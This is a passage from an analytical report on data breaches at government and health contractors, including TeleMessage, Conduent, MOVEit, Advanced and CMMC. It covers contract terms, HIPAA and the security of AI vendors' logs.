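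An outright ban on development with government data would also harm the public. CBP itself analyzed the trial images to refine its matching, and less accurate software leaves more travelers unrecognized. An agency can instead have the vendor's engineers work on the agency's machines, see the images there and take away only the improved software, after the agency has checked for copied images. This is slower, and the agency has to pay for the computers and the staff who check the files. The contract also has to state whether the vendor may use the improved model for other customers, since the model retains some of the data's value.

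### Why nobody can reissue a face

People can change a leaked password, but they can't change their face after a photograph of it is stolen. A face-recognition system turns a photograph into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face, and looks for similar templates. Because the person's face stays the same, each system that recognizes them will keep producing nearly the same template from it. An agency can protect its stored templates by scrambling them with a secret key and changing the key after a theft. This doesn't help with stolen photographs, because a thief can use ordinary software to compute a new template from a photograph.

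CBP's privacy office judged the risk to travelers low. The stolen files did not connect the faces to names or other personal details, and most people's faces are already visible on the street and often online. However, the theft revealed that a particular person had crossed the border in a particular place, and software can supply the missing name years later. Suppose a thief has 10 million named photographs from social media and a program that wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. Each stolen face would produce about

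10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

false matches, too many for the thief to pick out the right one. But the location of the trial is public. If the thief searches only 100,000 people who live near the crossing, each face produces 0.1 false matches on average, so a match will probably be the right person if many of the travelers are local. Better software lowers the false match rate further, which means that the stolen photographs can become more revealing over time.

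A breach of the government's main biometric database would have larger consequences. In 2020, this DHS database held named records on more than 250 million people, and the department shared it with the Justice and Defense Departments. If a vendor copied even 1% of it, more than 2.5 million people would lose control of biometrics they cannot replace.

### How an archive undid Signal's encryption

Agencies must by law preserve official messages, but the messaging app Signal keeps no central copy. It encrypts each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipients' devices can decrypt it, and Signal's servers relay text they cannot read. TeleMessage, an Israeli company owned by the Oregon firm Smarsh, sold modified versions of Signal, WhatsApp, Telegram and WeChat that also archived messages. The public learned of its Signal version after a Reuters photographer photographed Mike Waltz,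 then the national security adviser, using it in a cabinet meeting on April 30, 2025.

The journalist and programmer Micah Lee traced what the app did from its published code. Lee (2025), in *Despite misleading marketing, Israeli company TeleMessage, used by Trump officials*, describes the route:

1. The app sends and receives messages through Signal's own servers, with Signal's usual encryption.
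2. After the phone has decrypted a message, the app puts a copy in a queue on the phone.
3. At regular intervals the app sends the queued copies to TeleMessage's archive server, which ran on Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia.
4. The server looks up the customer's settings and passes the copies to the customer's own archive, such as an email server or a Microsoft 365 account.

The messages were safe between phones, but once they reached the archive server in step 3, a company outside the conversation could read them. TeleMessage had advertised "End-to-End encryption from the mobile phone through to the corporate archive". Lee had only a few days with the code, read only the Android version and thought that some of the traffic might have had some encryption. NIST's *CVE-2025-47729 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, supports his main finding. It states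 that the server held "cleartext copies" of messages, contrary to the company's documentation.

The archive also exposed people who had never heard of TeleMessage, because a person using ordinary Signal cannot tell that someone else in the chat has the modified version. Say that each of the 19 members of a group, the size of the chat in which officials discussed air raids on Yemen, has a 10% chance of using it. The chance that at least one does, and so copies the whole conversation to the vendor, is

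1 − 0.9^19 ≈ 0.86.

### What the hackers took and what CISA ordered

In early May 2025 a hacker got into TeleMessage's archive server in 15 to 20 minutes, by the hacker's own estimate. Lee, in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server*, explains that a diagnostic page gave anyone on the internet a copy of the server's memory. Messages passed through that memory in readable form, so each copy contained pieces of them. The copies also contained working usernames and passwords for the company's administrative panel. One screenshot of the panel showed contact details that seemed to cover 747 CBP officials, according to Lee and Cox (2025), in *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked*. Reporters called some of the numbers and reached a person who confirmed working for CBP.

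A second hacker took many files within a day or so, and on May 19 the nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets published 410 gigabytes of the server's memory. Reuters' *Hacker who breached communications app used by Trump aide stole data* (2025) identified more than 60 government users in the data, including customs officials, disaster responders, diplomatic staff, members of the Secret Service and at least one White House staffer. The messages covered about one day, and many were fragments. Reuters found nothing clearly sensitive and no chats by Waltz or other cabinet officials, although some groups seemed to concern senior officials' travel to the Vatican and Jordan.

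The stolen data was a small sample of what the design put at risk. The first hacker could probably have taken more, and said that anyone else could have found the same page in under half an hour. Nobody has established how long the page had been open or whether a foreign intelligence service had used it earlier. Jake Williams, a former NSA specialist, told Reuters that records of who talked to whom, and when, would be "top-tier intelligence access" even without the messages.

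Smarsh suspended the service on May 5, and CBP "immediately disabled" the app, according to Nextgov's *Signal clone used by Waltz to archive messages suspends services* (2025). On May 12, CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Federal civilian agencies must act on catalog entries by a deadline, and in this case they had until June 2 to apply the vendor's fixes, follow CISA's guidance for cloud services, or stop using the product. Reuters described the step as a recommendation, which it is for companies and other users outside the federal government. On July 1, CISA listed two more TeleMessage flaws, with a deadline of July 22. One was an insecure default setting, according to NIST (2025), and the other was the exposed copy of the server's memory.

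The service had been offline for four weeks by the first deadline, so the order did little to protect messages. It mainly kept agencies from going back to the app without a fix. Unlike the old flaw in the FBI's personnel software, which someone could have patched, this fault was on the vendor's server, so agencies could not fix it themselves and could only stop using the service.

### Broken terms and unsafe design

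Lawfare commented that record-keeping in government is a good thing, and ordinary Signal can delete messages automatically, which would lose the public record. But the vendor does not need to be able to read the messages it archives. The agency can create a pair of keys and put the public key, which can only lock messages, on its employees' phones. Each phone then encrypts the archive copy before sending it, the vendor carries and stores the locked copy, and the agency opens it with a private key that the vendor never has. With this design, the open diagnostic page would have given the hackers scrambled text.

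Under this design, the server would still handle the names and times that Williams worried about, unless the phone hid those too. The vendor would still write the app, so a dishonest employee could use an update to make it secretly copy messages. The agency would also have to guard its private key, and if it lost the key, it would lose the archive.

TeleMessage's open page was an ordinary mistake that an engineer could have fixed in minutes, and federal cloud authorization requires regular scans meant to find such mistakes. Closing the page would have stopped these two hackers, but TeleMessage's staff, and anyone who later found another way in, could still have read the messages. The table shows how the main safeguards would have worked in each case.

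| Safeguard | Perceptics | TeleMessage |
|---|---|---|
| Security clauses and staff training | In place, and staff ignored them | Would have left the messages readable on the server |
| Blocking USB drives | Would have stopped the copying as it happened | No effect |
| Scanning the vendor's servers from outside | Might have revealed a weakness, but not the copied images | Would probably have found the open page |
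| Reviewing the product's design before purchase | Might have revealed that images stayed on the computer at the crossing | Would have shown that the vendor could read everything |
| Encryption with a key that only the agency holds | Would have protected the images if the computer at the crossing could not decrypt them | Would have protected the text of the messages |

An agency can find a design fault before it signs a contract, because the fault is already in the product. Lee found the one in TeleMessage in a few days, using the published code. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried TeleMessage in 2024 and decided that it "did not fit our needs", although the agency did not mention security in its statement. It is not public whether CBP examined the design. An earlier audit suggests that CBP's checks on outside software were poor. DHS OIG (2021) found that between 2016 and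 2019 CBP did not scan 134 of 148 updates to its passport-control apps for vulnerabilities, because it relied on the developers' updates and did not always know when a new one came out.

Misconduct like that at Perceptics is harder to spot in advance, because a review before the trial would have found that the firm was trained and its contract had all the right clauses. The agency therefore has to limit what a vendor's staff can physically do and check what data the vendor holds, including after the work ends.

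Both cases raise the question of whether a contractor kept its commitments to the government. Senator Ron Wyden asked the Justice Department to investigate whether TeleMessage had promised encryption that it did not provide, in violation of the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that deceive the government to get paid. He also asked whether the design was the result of incompetence or a backdoor for foreign intelligence, according to his office's *Wyden Calls on DOJ to Investigate National Security Risks*. Lee saw no evidence that the company had shared messages with the Israeli government. If TeleMessage repeated its advertised encryption claim in its federal contracts, it may have been in breach from the day the service started, and its customers could have discovered this by testing the claim.

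### Border data in 2026

The best-documented recent theft of border agencies' data involved records on their own staff, and nobody has shown that it came through a vendor. In October 2026, a group calling itself the Department of Peace published records on more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors, citing its opposition to immigration enforcement (DiMolfetta, 2026, *DHS personnel leak exposes contact details and sensitive job information*). About 21,000 of the records concerned CBP staff, according to *Хакер викрав персональні дані тисяч співробітників Служби внутрішньої безпеки США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that relays TechCrunch's reporting. The records included job titles, mobile numbers and office locations.

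The hacker claimed to have taken the data from the sign-on service that Okta provides to DHS. *A severe operational failure that places the physical safety of undercover personnel* (Kelly, 2026) reports the group's claim that it used compromised user credentials. If both claims are true, the outside service may have worked as intended and let in someone with a valid login. The Washington Post's *Hackers identify thousands of DHS employees in massive data breach* (2026) quotes the department as saying only that it was "aware of a potential breach". Earlier in the year, the same hacker had claimed to have stolen thousands of DHS contracts with private companies, including surveillance suppliers. Other attackers could use such contracts to choose which firms to target.

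Vendors are handling more of this data. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that arrests and deports people, awarded Thomson Reuters a $125 million contract for data and analytics, according to *ICE's $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems* (Kimery, 2026). ICE is also using the software MuleSoft to link its investigators' data with its deportation officers' data, and it already runs 12 AI applications, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026). Linking the records makes searches faster for officers, but also for anyone who steals an account with broad access. If the Anzalduas images had been in a linked system, Perceptics' staff might have taken people's names as well as images of their faces.

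The encryption that would have protected TeleMessage's archive does not fully protect an AI application, because the model needs unencrypted text to work. Even confidential computing does not help if the vendor's application then writes every question and answer to an ordinary log. Like Perceptics, the vendor would also have a motive to keep this data, since real questions from officers are some of the best material for improving the product. Perceptics' contract prohibited the copying, so a clause against reuse is not enough. The agency can keep the log in its own storage, encrypted with a key that the vendor's engineers do not have, and show them single entries when something breaks.

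## Health systems: Conduent, Medicare contractors and an NHS supplier

Conduent, a New Jersey company that does back-office work for health insurers and state governments, lost records on about 62 million people, compared with the roughly 100,000 travelers whose photographs Perceptics lost. In 2023 hackers took Medicare records from two US contractors through a flaw in a file-transfer product, and in 2022 a ransomware attack on a British supplier cut parts of the National Health Service (NHS) off from their patient records. No public account links AI to any of these breaches, but similar firms now bring AI models into health administration.

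### Conduent: 84 days inside, 17 months to count

In 2025 Conduent processed over 454 million claims for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and paid out about $80 billion in government benefits, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). It serves 46 US states and also prints letters and processes documents for private insurers. This work requires names, Social Security numbers and medical details, so the company keeps copies on its own machines.

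Intruders entered Conduent's network on October 21, 2024. HIPAA Guide's *Conduent Business Services Confirms 2024 Data Breach Affected 62.2 Million Individuals* traces the entry to stolen credentials for the company's virtual private network (VPN). The intruders moved through the network, copied files and then encrypted systems with ransomware. Conduent discovered them on January 13, 2025, the day the attack disrupted its operations. Agencies in Wisconsin and Oklahoma reported problems with payments and customer support, according to Security Affairs' *Government contractor Conduent disclosed a data breach*. It is not public whether the VPN required anything besides a password.

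A ransomware gang called SafePay claimed to have taken 8.5 terabytes. If that is right, the average flow of stolen data over the 84 days was

8.5 × 10^12 × 8 / (84 × 86,400) ≈ 9.4 × 10^6 bits per second,

or 9.4 megabits per second, about as much as two high-definition video streams. A cap of 10 megabits per second, like the one that could expose a theft of model weights, would have made almost no difference at Conduent, because nobody at the company noticed the intruders for almost three months.

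Conduent confirmed a cyberattack in January 2025, when the outages were already visible, and told investors in April that the attackers had copied files containing personal data. Letters to the people affected began to go out in October. In *Notice of Security Incident*, a letter from Conduent's lawyer to Iowa's attorney general, Desai (2025) gives October 24 as the mailing date for Iowa residents, 284 days after the discovery. Desai says a review team had to work through complex files to identify whose details they held, and that Conduent notified its affected clients when the review ended.

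The count rose for about eight months after the first letters.

| Date | People affected | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10,515,849 | Notice to Oregon's attorney general |
| February 2026 | 15,494,592 in Texas alone, up from about 4 million in October | Texas attorney general's office |
| February 2026 | 25 million or more | Wisconsin's consumer protection department |
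| About June 2026 | 62,224,658 | Federal breach portal |

HIPAA Guide treats the October figure of 10.5 million as the number of people affected in Oregon and adds it to the Texas figure to reach 25 million. Oregon has only about 4 million residents, so the October figure must have been the national count at the time. The Wisconsin figure, reported in PYMNTS's *Wisconsin Reveals Conduent Breach Affected 25 Million Americans*, is separate evidence for a total of about 25 million in February. That month the federal portal still listed 42,616 people, less than a thousandth of the final number.

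*Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action* (Coker, 2026) reports that the proposed settlement divides the 62 million people affected into 22 million whose details were in readily accessible files and about 40 million whose details were in complex backup files. The larger group faced less risk, but the complexity protects them less than it might seem. Conduent's reviewers needed more than a year because they had to identify every person and client, whereas a thief with software that can read the backups could search for nine-digit numbers and stop after finding enough to sell.

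Conduent has said that it knows of no misuse of the data, and SafePay's website no longer lists the company. According to HIPAA Guide, the removal suggests that the two sides negotiated a payment. Other possible explanations are that the gang sold the data or invented its claim, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Missouri Regulators Claim Conduent is Stonewalling State’s Data Breach Investigation* (2026).

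Conduent is best known for its state contracts, but most victims of its data breach came through its private business. Levine (2026) reports in *Conduent $80M Data Breach Settlement Not Yet Approved* that Conduent held most people's data because it worked for their current or former health plan, while a smaller number came through an employer or a government benefits program. Oklahoma's human services agency lost some services in January 2025 but learned that the breach had not exposed its sensitive data.

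State regulators still struggled to find out who was on the list. Missouri's insurance regulator said in 2026 that Conduent had not given it enough information to assess the breach. Conduent replied that it was not licensed by the regulator, did not know which of its clients were, and had no authority to speak for them. The regulator then asked every insurer that had used Conduent "directly or indirectly" to come forward. By then, the deadline to sign up for free credit monitoring had passed, although Conduent had not yet confirmed how many people needed it.

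#### The legal outcome so far

On October 16, 2026, Conduent agreed to pay $80 million, or about $1.29 per person, to settle the class actions, without admitting fault. The plaintiffs' lawyers may ask for up to 34% of the settlement. Everyone in the class would get a year of credit or medical data monitoring. People with documented fraud losses could claim up to $3,500, and the 22 million could also claim a share of whatever was left.

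On October 22, Judge Michael Farbiarz declined to give the settlement preliminary approval until he had more information, and he gave the plaintiffs until November 5 to supply it. Levine reports that the judge could not assess the $80 million without an estimate of the total possible damages. The judge also asked how much direct cash the class had given up to get the monitoring, and what people usually pay for such a service.

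Conduent told investors it does not expect the settlement to have a material effect on its finances, because it has insurance. It also set aside $25 million to notify people, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and expects insurance to cover anything above that. It promised better security as part of the settlement, but a payment that barely affects its accounts gives it little financial reason to do more than its insurer requires.

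### How one flaw in MOVEit reached several agencies

Insurers and claims processors exchange files that are too large for email, and many use MOVEit Transfer, from the US company Progress Software. Each customer runs the software on a server that accepts connections from the internet, so its partners can send and collect files. On May 27, 2023, during a US holiday weekend, a criminal group called Cl0p began exploiting a flaw in MOVEit that Progress did not know about.

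The flaw allowed SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor's input runs as a command in the database behind a web page. MOVEit failed in one place to treat input as plain data, which let Cl0p take control without a password. The group then installed a small program that listed the server's files and sent them out. Disk encryption gave little protection because the intruders fetched the files through MOVEit, which decrypts them for its users.

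Progress published a fix on May 31. Cl0p had needed only four days because every server ran the same code, so one automated attack worked on all of them. The security firm Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 organizations and 90 million people affected. An agency that treated its 20 suppliers as separate risks could have had several of them compromised in the same weekend.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. The attackers did not enter its systems, but its data was on two contractors' MOVEit servers:

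- Maximus, which administers government benefit programs, told CMS about the intrusion on June 2, 2023. In July CMS said that the breach affected about 612,000 current Medicare beneficiaries. Maximus told investors that the files held personal data on 8 to 11 million people across its customers.
- Wisconsin Physicians Service (WPS), which processes Medicare claims in several Midwestern states, installed the fix in early June 2023, looked for signs of theft and found none. In May 2024, after receiving new information, it investigated again with a security firm and found that intruders had copied files before the fix. CMS announced in September 2024 that it and WPS were notifying 946,801 current beneficiaries. The total that CMS reported to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which was not limited to current beneficiaries, was about 3.1 million.

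The same flaw exposed the records of about 4 million people held for Colorado's Medicaid agency, whose contractor IBM used MOVEit.

Intruders took at most four days to steal the files from WPS, whose customers learned of the theft 15 months later. Installing the fix closed the vulnerability, but the files had already been copied, and the first investigation falsely reassured CMS. A contractor in that position would do better to assume that intruders copied every file on the server until it can rule that out from its logs.

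Neither contractor could have installed a fix before May 31, because none existed. They did control how much data was on the server. If a contractor receives one file a week and deletes each a week after delivery, rather than a year after, an intruder finds one or two files instead of 52. Partners can also encrypt files with the recipient's key before uploading them, as TeleMessage could have done with its archive. CMS mailed new Medicare cards with new numbers to people whose numbers the thieves might have taken, a remedy that border officials lack for stolen face images.

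### Advanced and the UK's first fine on a processor

On August 4, 2022, ransomware hit Advanced, a Birmingham company that supplies software to the NHS and to care providers. Its products included the system used by much of NHS 111, the telephone service for urgent but non-emergency problems. Call handlers went back to pen and paper. Some mental health services lost access to patient records for weeks, so clinicians treated people without seeing their histories.

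The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, fined Advanced £3.07 million in March 2025. It found that the hackers had got in through a customer account without multifactor login, which Advanced's health subsidiary had introduced on many systems but not all. The subsidiary also had gaps in its vulnerability scanning and patching. The hackers took data on 79,404 people, including details of how to get into the homes of 890 people who received care there. The ICO had first proposed a fine of £6.09 million and reduced it partly because Advanced had worked closely with the police, the NHS and the national cybersecurity agency after the attack. Advanced agreed not to appeal.

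The fine was the ICO's first against a data processor, which under UK law handles personal data on the instructions of a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here the health and care bodies were the controllers and Advanced was their processor. Until 2018 the law placed security duties only on controllers, so the regulator would have had to pursue the NHS instead. The law then gave processors a security duty of their own, but nearly seven years passed before the ICO fined one for breaking it.

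Fining Advanced puts the penalty on the organization that could have prevented the breach. A hospital that bought Advanced's software could not turn on multifactor login for the company's other customers. The fine's weaknesses are that it took more than two and a half years and that the money goes to the government, not to the people whose data was stolen.

US authorities can also pursue a supplier directly. Smalley (2026), in *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack*, reports that the medical transcription firm Perry Johnson recently agreed to pay $300,000 in a settlement with four states over a breach that exposed more than 13 million people's data, and will owe another $9.7 million if it fails to make the security changes it promised. New York's attorney general found that the firm had no multifactor login, and that its monitoring software had recorded the intruder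 without alerting the security team. The $300,000 is small for a breach of that size, but the conditional sum makes it expensive for the firm to leave the faults in place.

### What the business associate rule covers

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 is the basis of US health privacy law. It applies to "covered entities", which are health plans (including Medicare and state Medicaid programs), most health care providers, and the clearinghouses that convert billing data sent between them. A company that handles identifiable health information for a covered entity is a business associate, as Conduent, Maximus and WPS were in this work.

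A business associate must sign a contract that limits what it may do with the information, and it must pass the same terms to its subcontractors, a form of flow-down. It must also follow the Security Rule, HIPAA's regulation on protecting electronic health records. HHS has been able to penalize business associates directly since 2013. The ICO first used its equivalent power in 2025.

HIPAA requires a covered entity to obtain a supplier's written assurances but not to check them. Progress was not a business associate for the MOVEit servers its customers ran, because it sold them the software without handling their patients' data, so HIPAA did not apply to it there even though its code had failed. People whose records leak cannot sue under HIPAA, so the plaintiffs against Conduent relied on claims such as negligence. HIPAA also does not cover other data that a supplier holds for an agency,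 such as child support payments or toll records.

Under HIPAA, a business associate has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the covered entity, which then usually has up to 60 days to tell the patients. Counted from January 13, 2025, those limits would have expired on March 14 and May 13, months before Conduent's first letters. Conduent could argue that it had not discovered a breach of any particular client's records until its review identified those records. HIPAA Guide expects a federal investigation, but notes that a company can suffer a large breach and still have complied with the rules. The law firm Vorys warns that health plans may also have duties under HIPAA and their contracts when the breach happens at a third party.

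### The proposed Security Rule

In January 2025 HHS published a proposal to tighten the Security Rule. A firm may currently leave out some measures, including encryption of stored records, if it documents why they are not reasonable for it. The proposal would remove most of that discretion and require multifactor login, encryption and network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. Firms would also have to scan for vulnerabilities every six months and commission a simulated attack every year.

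It would also stop covered entities from relying on unchecked assurances. At least once every 12 months, each covered entity would have to obtain from each business associate a written analysis of the associate's technical safeguards by someone with suitable expertise, and a written certification that the safeguards are in place. Business associates would have to obtain the same from their subcontractors.

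These changes are not in force. HIPAA Guide still described them as a proposal in mid-2026, and the proposal would give firms 240 days to comply after a final rule is published, so the older requirements still apply in December 2026. HHS continues to enforce them, and in April it announced four settlements over ransomware breaches that had affected more than 427,000 people (HHS, 2026).

Industry groups and health systems have criticized the proposal. HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion, and a small clinic would have to collect paperwork from every billing firm and software host it uses. HIPAA Guide argues that the size of recent breaches shows HHS's voluntary security goals are not enough. The case for segmentation is strong at Conduent, where intruders moved from the VPN to files on tens of millions of people. A yearly certificate would probably have done less, because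 the proposal lets the supplier's own staff write the analysis. No certificate would have revealed the unknown flaw in MOVEit.

### AI models in health administration

State agencies may now be using AI through a contractor without having bought an AI system. Conduent's annual report describes work to build generative AI into document management, fraud detection and claims decisions, with more than 20 priority uses in 2025 and a joint program with Microsoft. In a more visible experiment, CMS has paid technology companies since January 2026 to use AI in reviewing requests for certain Medicare procedures in six states. CMS says that licensed clinicians make the final decision to refuse a request. This protects patients from bad automated refusals but doesn't affect how well the companies guard the records.

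The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, launched an assistant called Elsa for its staff on June 2, 2025. Employees can use it to summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels and speed up reviews of clinical trial plans. Ars Technica reported that the consulting firm Deloitte was developing it on Anthropic's Claude. The FDA's announcement gives three protections:

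1. Elsa runs in a "high-security GovCloud environment", GovCloud being Amazon's name for its cloud regions for government customers.
2. Staff can use internal documents while "all information" stays within the agency.
3. The models do not train on data that regulated companies submit.

The third promise matters most to drug makers, whose unpublished trial results and manufacturing methods would be valuable to competitors, but it is also the hardest for them to check from outside. The second promise is unclear about whether an integrator's engineers, who can often read an application's prompts, count as being within the agency. The announcement does not specify who has privileged access or how long the system keeps its logs.

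HIPAA would not fill those gaps, because the FDA is acting here as a regulator, not as a health plan or provider. The agency's protections come from federal security law and its contracts. At a state Medicaid agency, a vendor that sends patients' records to a model would be a business associate, and so would a model developer that processes those records on its own service. HIPAA does not cover information once the identifying details are removed, so a vendor whose contract lets it remove them may then use the records to train or test its own products.

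AI vendors can lose the same records as other health contractors. In June 2026 Xsolis, which sells an AI platform to the health care industry, confirmed a breach affecting 1.4 million people, according to *US healthcare AI platform Xsolis confirms data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The stolen data included Social Security numbers and health insurance information. The platform was not a government deployment, and the breach is not evidence that the AI was at fault.

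An agency that connects patient records to a model can use the contract to limit how long the vendor keeps the application's log, where prompts and answers build up much as old files did on the MOVEit servers. If the log grows evenly and the vendor deletes entries after 30 days, a thief who copies it gets about a twelfth of what a one-year log would hold. The agency should also ask for a list of the people whose records the application has handled, updated as it runs, so that it would not need 17 months to work out whom to warn after a theft.

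## Checking contractors' own networks: CMMC and Section 1513

For years the US Defense Department largely accepted written promises of security from the firms that hold its controlled unclassified information, much as HIPAA lets a health agency do with its suppliers. It then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to show that they protect this information on their own networks. Outside assessors were due to take over much of the checking in November 2026, but the department suspended that change on July 13, 2026. A law passed in December 2025 requires the department to extend CMMC to AI, including model weights.

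### The duty to protect and to report

The duty is older than CMMC. Since the end of 2017, a standard clause in defense contracts (252.204-7012) has required firms that handle CUI to follow SP 800-171. That publication, from the US standards agency NIST, lists 110 requirements for protecting CUI on computers outside the government. They cover matters such as who may log in, what the logs record, how a firm screens its staff and how quickly it fixes known flaws. Several describe measures that were missing in the civilian cases, where the clause did not apply. One requires a firm to protect its data when an employee leaves, which Opexus failed to do when it left Muneeb Akhter logged in.

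The clause also requires a contractor to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours and to keep images of the affected systems for 90 days for investigators. Perceptics had one hour to report under its terms with DHS, and a health contractor can have 60 days under HIPAA. The 72 hours run from discovery, so the rule doesn't help with an intruder the firm hasn't noticed, such as the one who spent 84 days inside Conduent.

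Contractors must include the clause in their contracts with any subcontractor that handles the same information. At first the department had no routine way to check whether firms complied. Since late 2020 it has required them to score themselves against SP 800-171 and post the result in a department database.

### Three levels and one score

CMMC requires contractors to prove that they meet existing security requirements and adds no new ones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. The first Trump administration started the program in 2019. Contractors complained that it was too complicated and expensive for small firms, so the department reorganized it as CMMC 2.0, which has three levels.

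| Level | Information the firm holds | What it must have in place | Who checks under the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract details that are not public | 15 basic safeguards | The firm, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | An accredited outside assessor every three years, or the firm itself for some contracts |
| 3 | CUI that advanced state hackers are most likely to seek | The 110 requirements and 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, every three years |

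The department planned to phase the levels in. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and required only self-assessments. Starting November 10, 2026, Phase 2 would have required contractors to hold a certificate from an outside assessor to win many contracts. Phase 3 would have brought in the government's own Level 3 assessors a year later.

A Level 2 score starts at 110, and the firm subtracts 5, 3 or 1 points for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much harm the gap could do. Suppose a firm never scans its computers for vulnerabilities (5 points), gives staff more access than they need (3 points) and has missed two minor requirements (1 point each). Its score is

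110 − 5 − 3 − 1 − 1 = 100.

A firm that fails everything scores −203, because the deductions add up to 313.

A firm that scores at least 88 can get conditional status, which lets it win contracts while it closes the remaining gaps within 180 days. But nearly all the gaps must be one-point requirements, so the firm in the example does not qualify. Neither does a firm whose only fault is that it never scans for vulnerabilities, though it scores 105. A firm with 22 one-point gaps can qualify if none of them is on a short list of requirements that it must meet from the start. Reaching the threshold is therefore weak evidence by itself that a firm is secure.

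NIST breaks the 110 requirements into 320 separate points to verify, and a requirement is met only if every point under it is met. A manager who reads "limit access to authorized users" and thinks of the company's passwords may record a pass in good faith, while an assessor would ask for the list of users, the name of the person who approved it, and the accounts of people who have left.

### The two scores of MORSECORP

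MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that works for the Army and the Air Force, posted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that the correct score was −142. The company did not correct the posted score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 the Department of Justice announced that the company had agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

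A score of 104 means a firm has lost 6 points, perhaps for two medium-sized gaps, while a score of −142 means it has lost 252 of the 313 points it can lose. The consultant found that the company had fully implemented only 22% of the requirements, or about 24 of the 110. The company also admitted that it had used an outside provider to host its email without making sure the provider met the government's security standard for cloud services. For almost two and a half years, anyone at the department who looked up the company's score would have seen a nearly perfect one.

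The government brought the case under the False Claims Act, the law Senator Wyden cited in the TeleMessage affair. A firm is liable if it knowingly makes a false statement to get paid, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth but not an honest mistake. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim, although settlements are usually lower. A private person who knows of the fraud can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The whistleblower against MORSECORP received $851,000, about 18% of the settlement.

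For the first score, the government would have had to show that the company knew or recklessly ignored how bad its security was. The 11 months after the consultant's finding are much harder to defend, because by then the company had the correct figure in writing.

The case also shows how much self-assessment depends on luck. Someone with inside knowledge came forward, and no routine check had flagged the score. Assume that the government catches 1 in 100 firms that post a false score, and that each of them pays what MORSECORP paid. The expected penalty is

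$4,600,000 × 0.01 = $46,000,

which is about the price of one outside assessment and far less than the cost of fixing a badly secured network. Smaller firms would usually pay less, since the government's losses depend on the value of their contracts. On the other hand, a firm that loses its reputation with the department may lose much more than the settlement.

*Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, warns that this liability may matter more now that self-assessment is the main check. The Defense Department has used Department of War as a second name since September 2025. Contractors must also affirm every year that they still comply, and Akin's *DoD Begins Phased Implementation of CMMC Final Rule* advises them to keep records to support the affirmation.

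### What the department suspended

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed the suspension on July 10, 2026, and announced it three days later with Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of acquisition. The suspension halted Phase 2 and the later phases and gave a new task force 60 days to review the whole program. Self-assessments, the 110 requirements and the reporting rule stayed in force. The department said it would also carry out some assessments itself.

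Under the instructions Jenner & Block describes, program offices may ask bidders only for self-assessments. They must remove requirements for outside assessments from open solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next modification or before the next option period. Even an office buying a sensitive AI system may not require an outside CMMC assessment in its contract.

Davies told reporters that the department was "not reducing cybersecurity", and the written requirements did not change. But the suspension removed the means of checking whether firms meet them, and the MORSECORP case suggests that some do not.

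### Cost and the number of assessors

Davies gave two main reasons for the suspension. The first was that data from the U.S. Small Business Administration suggested the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year. The second was that more than 100,000 companies needed assessment and only around 100 organizations were approved to assess them. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) counted 103 of these organizations in May, or one for almost 1,000 companies.

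Assessors were in short supply. Payam Pourkhomami, whose company OSIbeyond does not carry out assessments, told Host that roughly 1% of the 100,000 firms had a Level 2 certificate. By August, about 2,000 firms had been certified since early 2025, according to The Cyber AB, the body that accredits the assessors. If both figures are right, assessors were certifying perhaps 300 firms a month as the deadline approached, and at that rate the remaining 98,000 would take more than 25 years. Firms needed a certificate only when they competed for a contract that required one, so fewer would have needed one in the first year, but the queue would still have been far too long.

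GAO had already reported in March 2026 that the department had not assessed and documented how it would cope if private assessors could not meet demand. Officials replied that leaders could issue waivers. GAO thought waivers would leave the underlying problem in place and might undermine the program if they became common.

The cost estimates are harder to interpret. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration put the cost of certification for a small firm at up to about $593,800. An annual cost of $7 billion, spread evenly over 100,000 firms, comes to $70,000 per firm. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to defense contractors, puts the assessment alone at $30,000 to $50,000 per company. For the roughly 80,000 companies in its estimate, that totals $2.4 billion to $4 billion, or about $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion a year if each company is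 assessed every three years.

If PreVeil is roughly right, assessors' fees are less than a fifth of the $7 billion. The rest is presumably the cost of meeting the requirements and documenting compliance. Firms that handle CUI have had to meet the requirements since 2017, so the suspension should save a compliant firm only the fee and some paperwork. The suspension saves the most money for a firm that had told the department it was compliant when it was not.

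The paperwork is still a burden. DefenseScoop reported that the main hurdle is often updating a company's internal processes and responsibilities to prove compliance, which can cost a firm a lot without making it safer. A machine shop with 15 employees may have nobody who can write a security plan that an assessor will accept.

### For and against the pause

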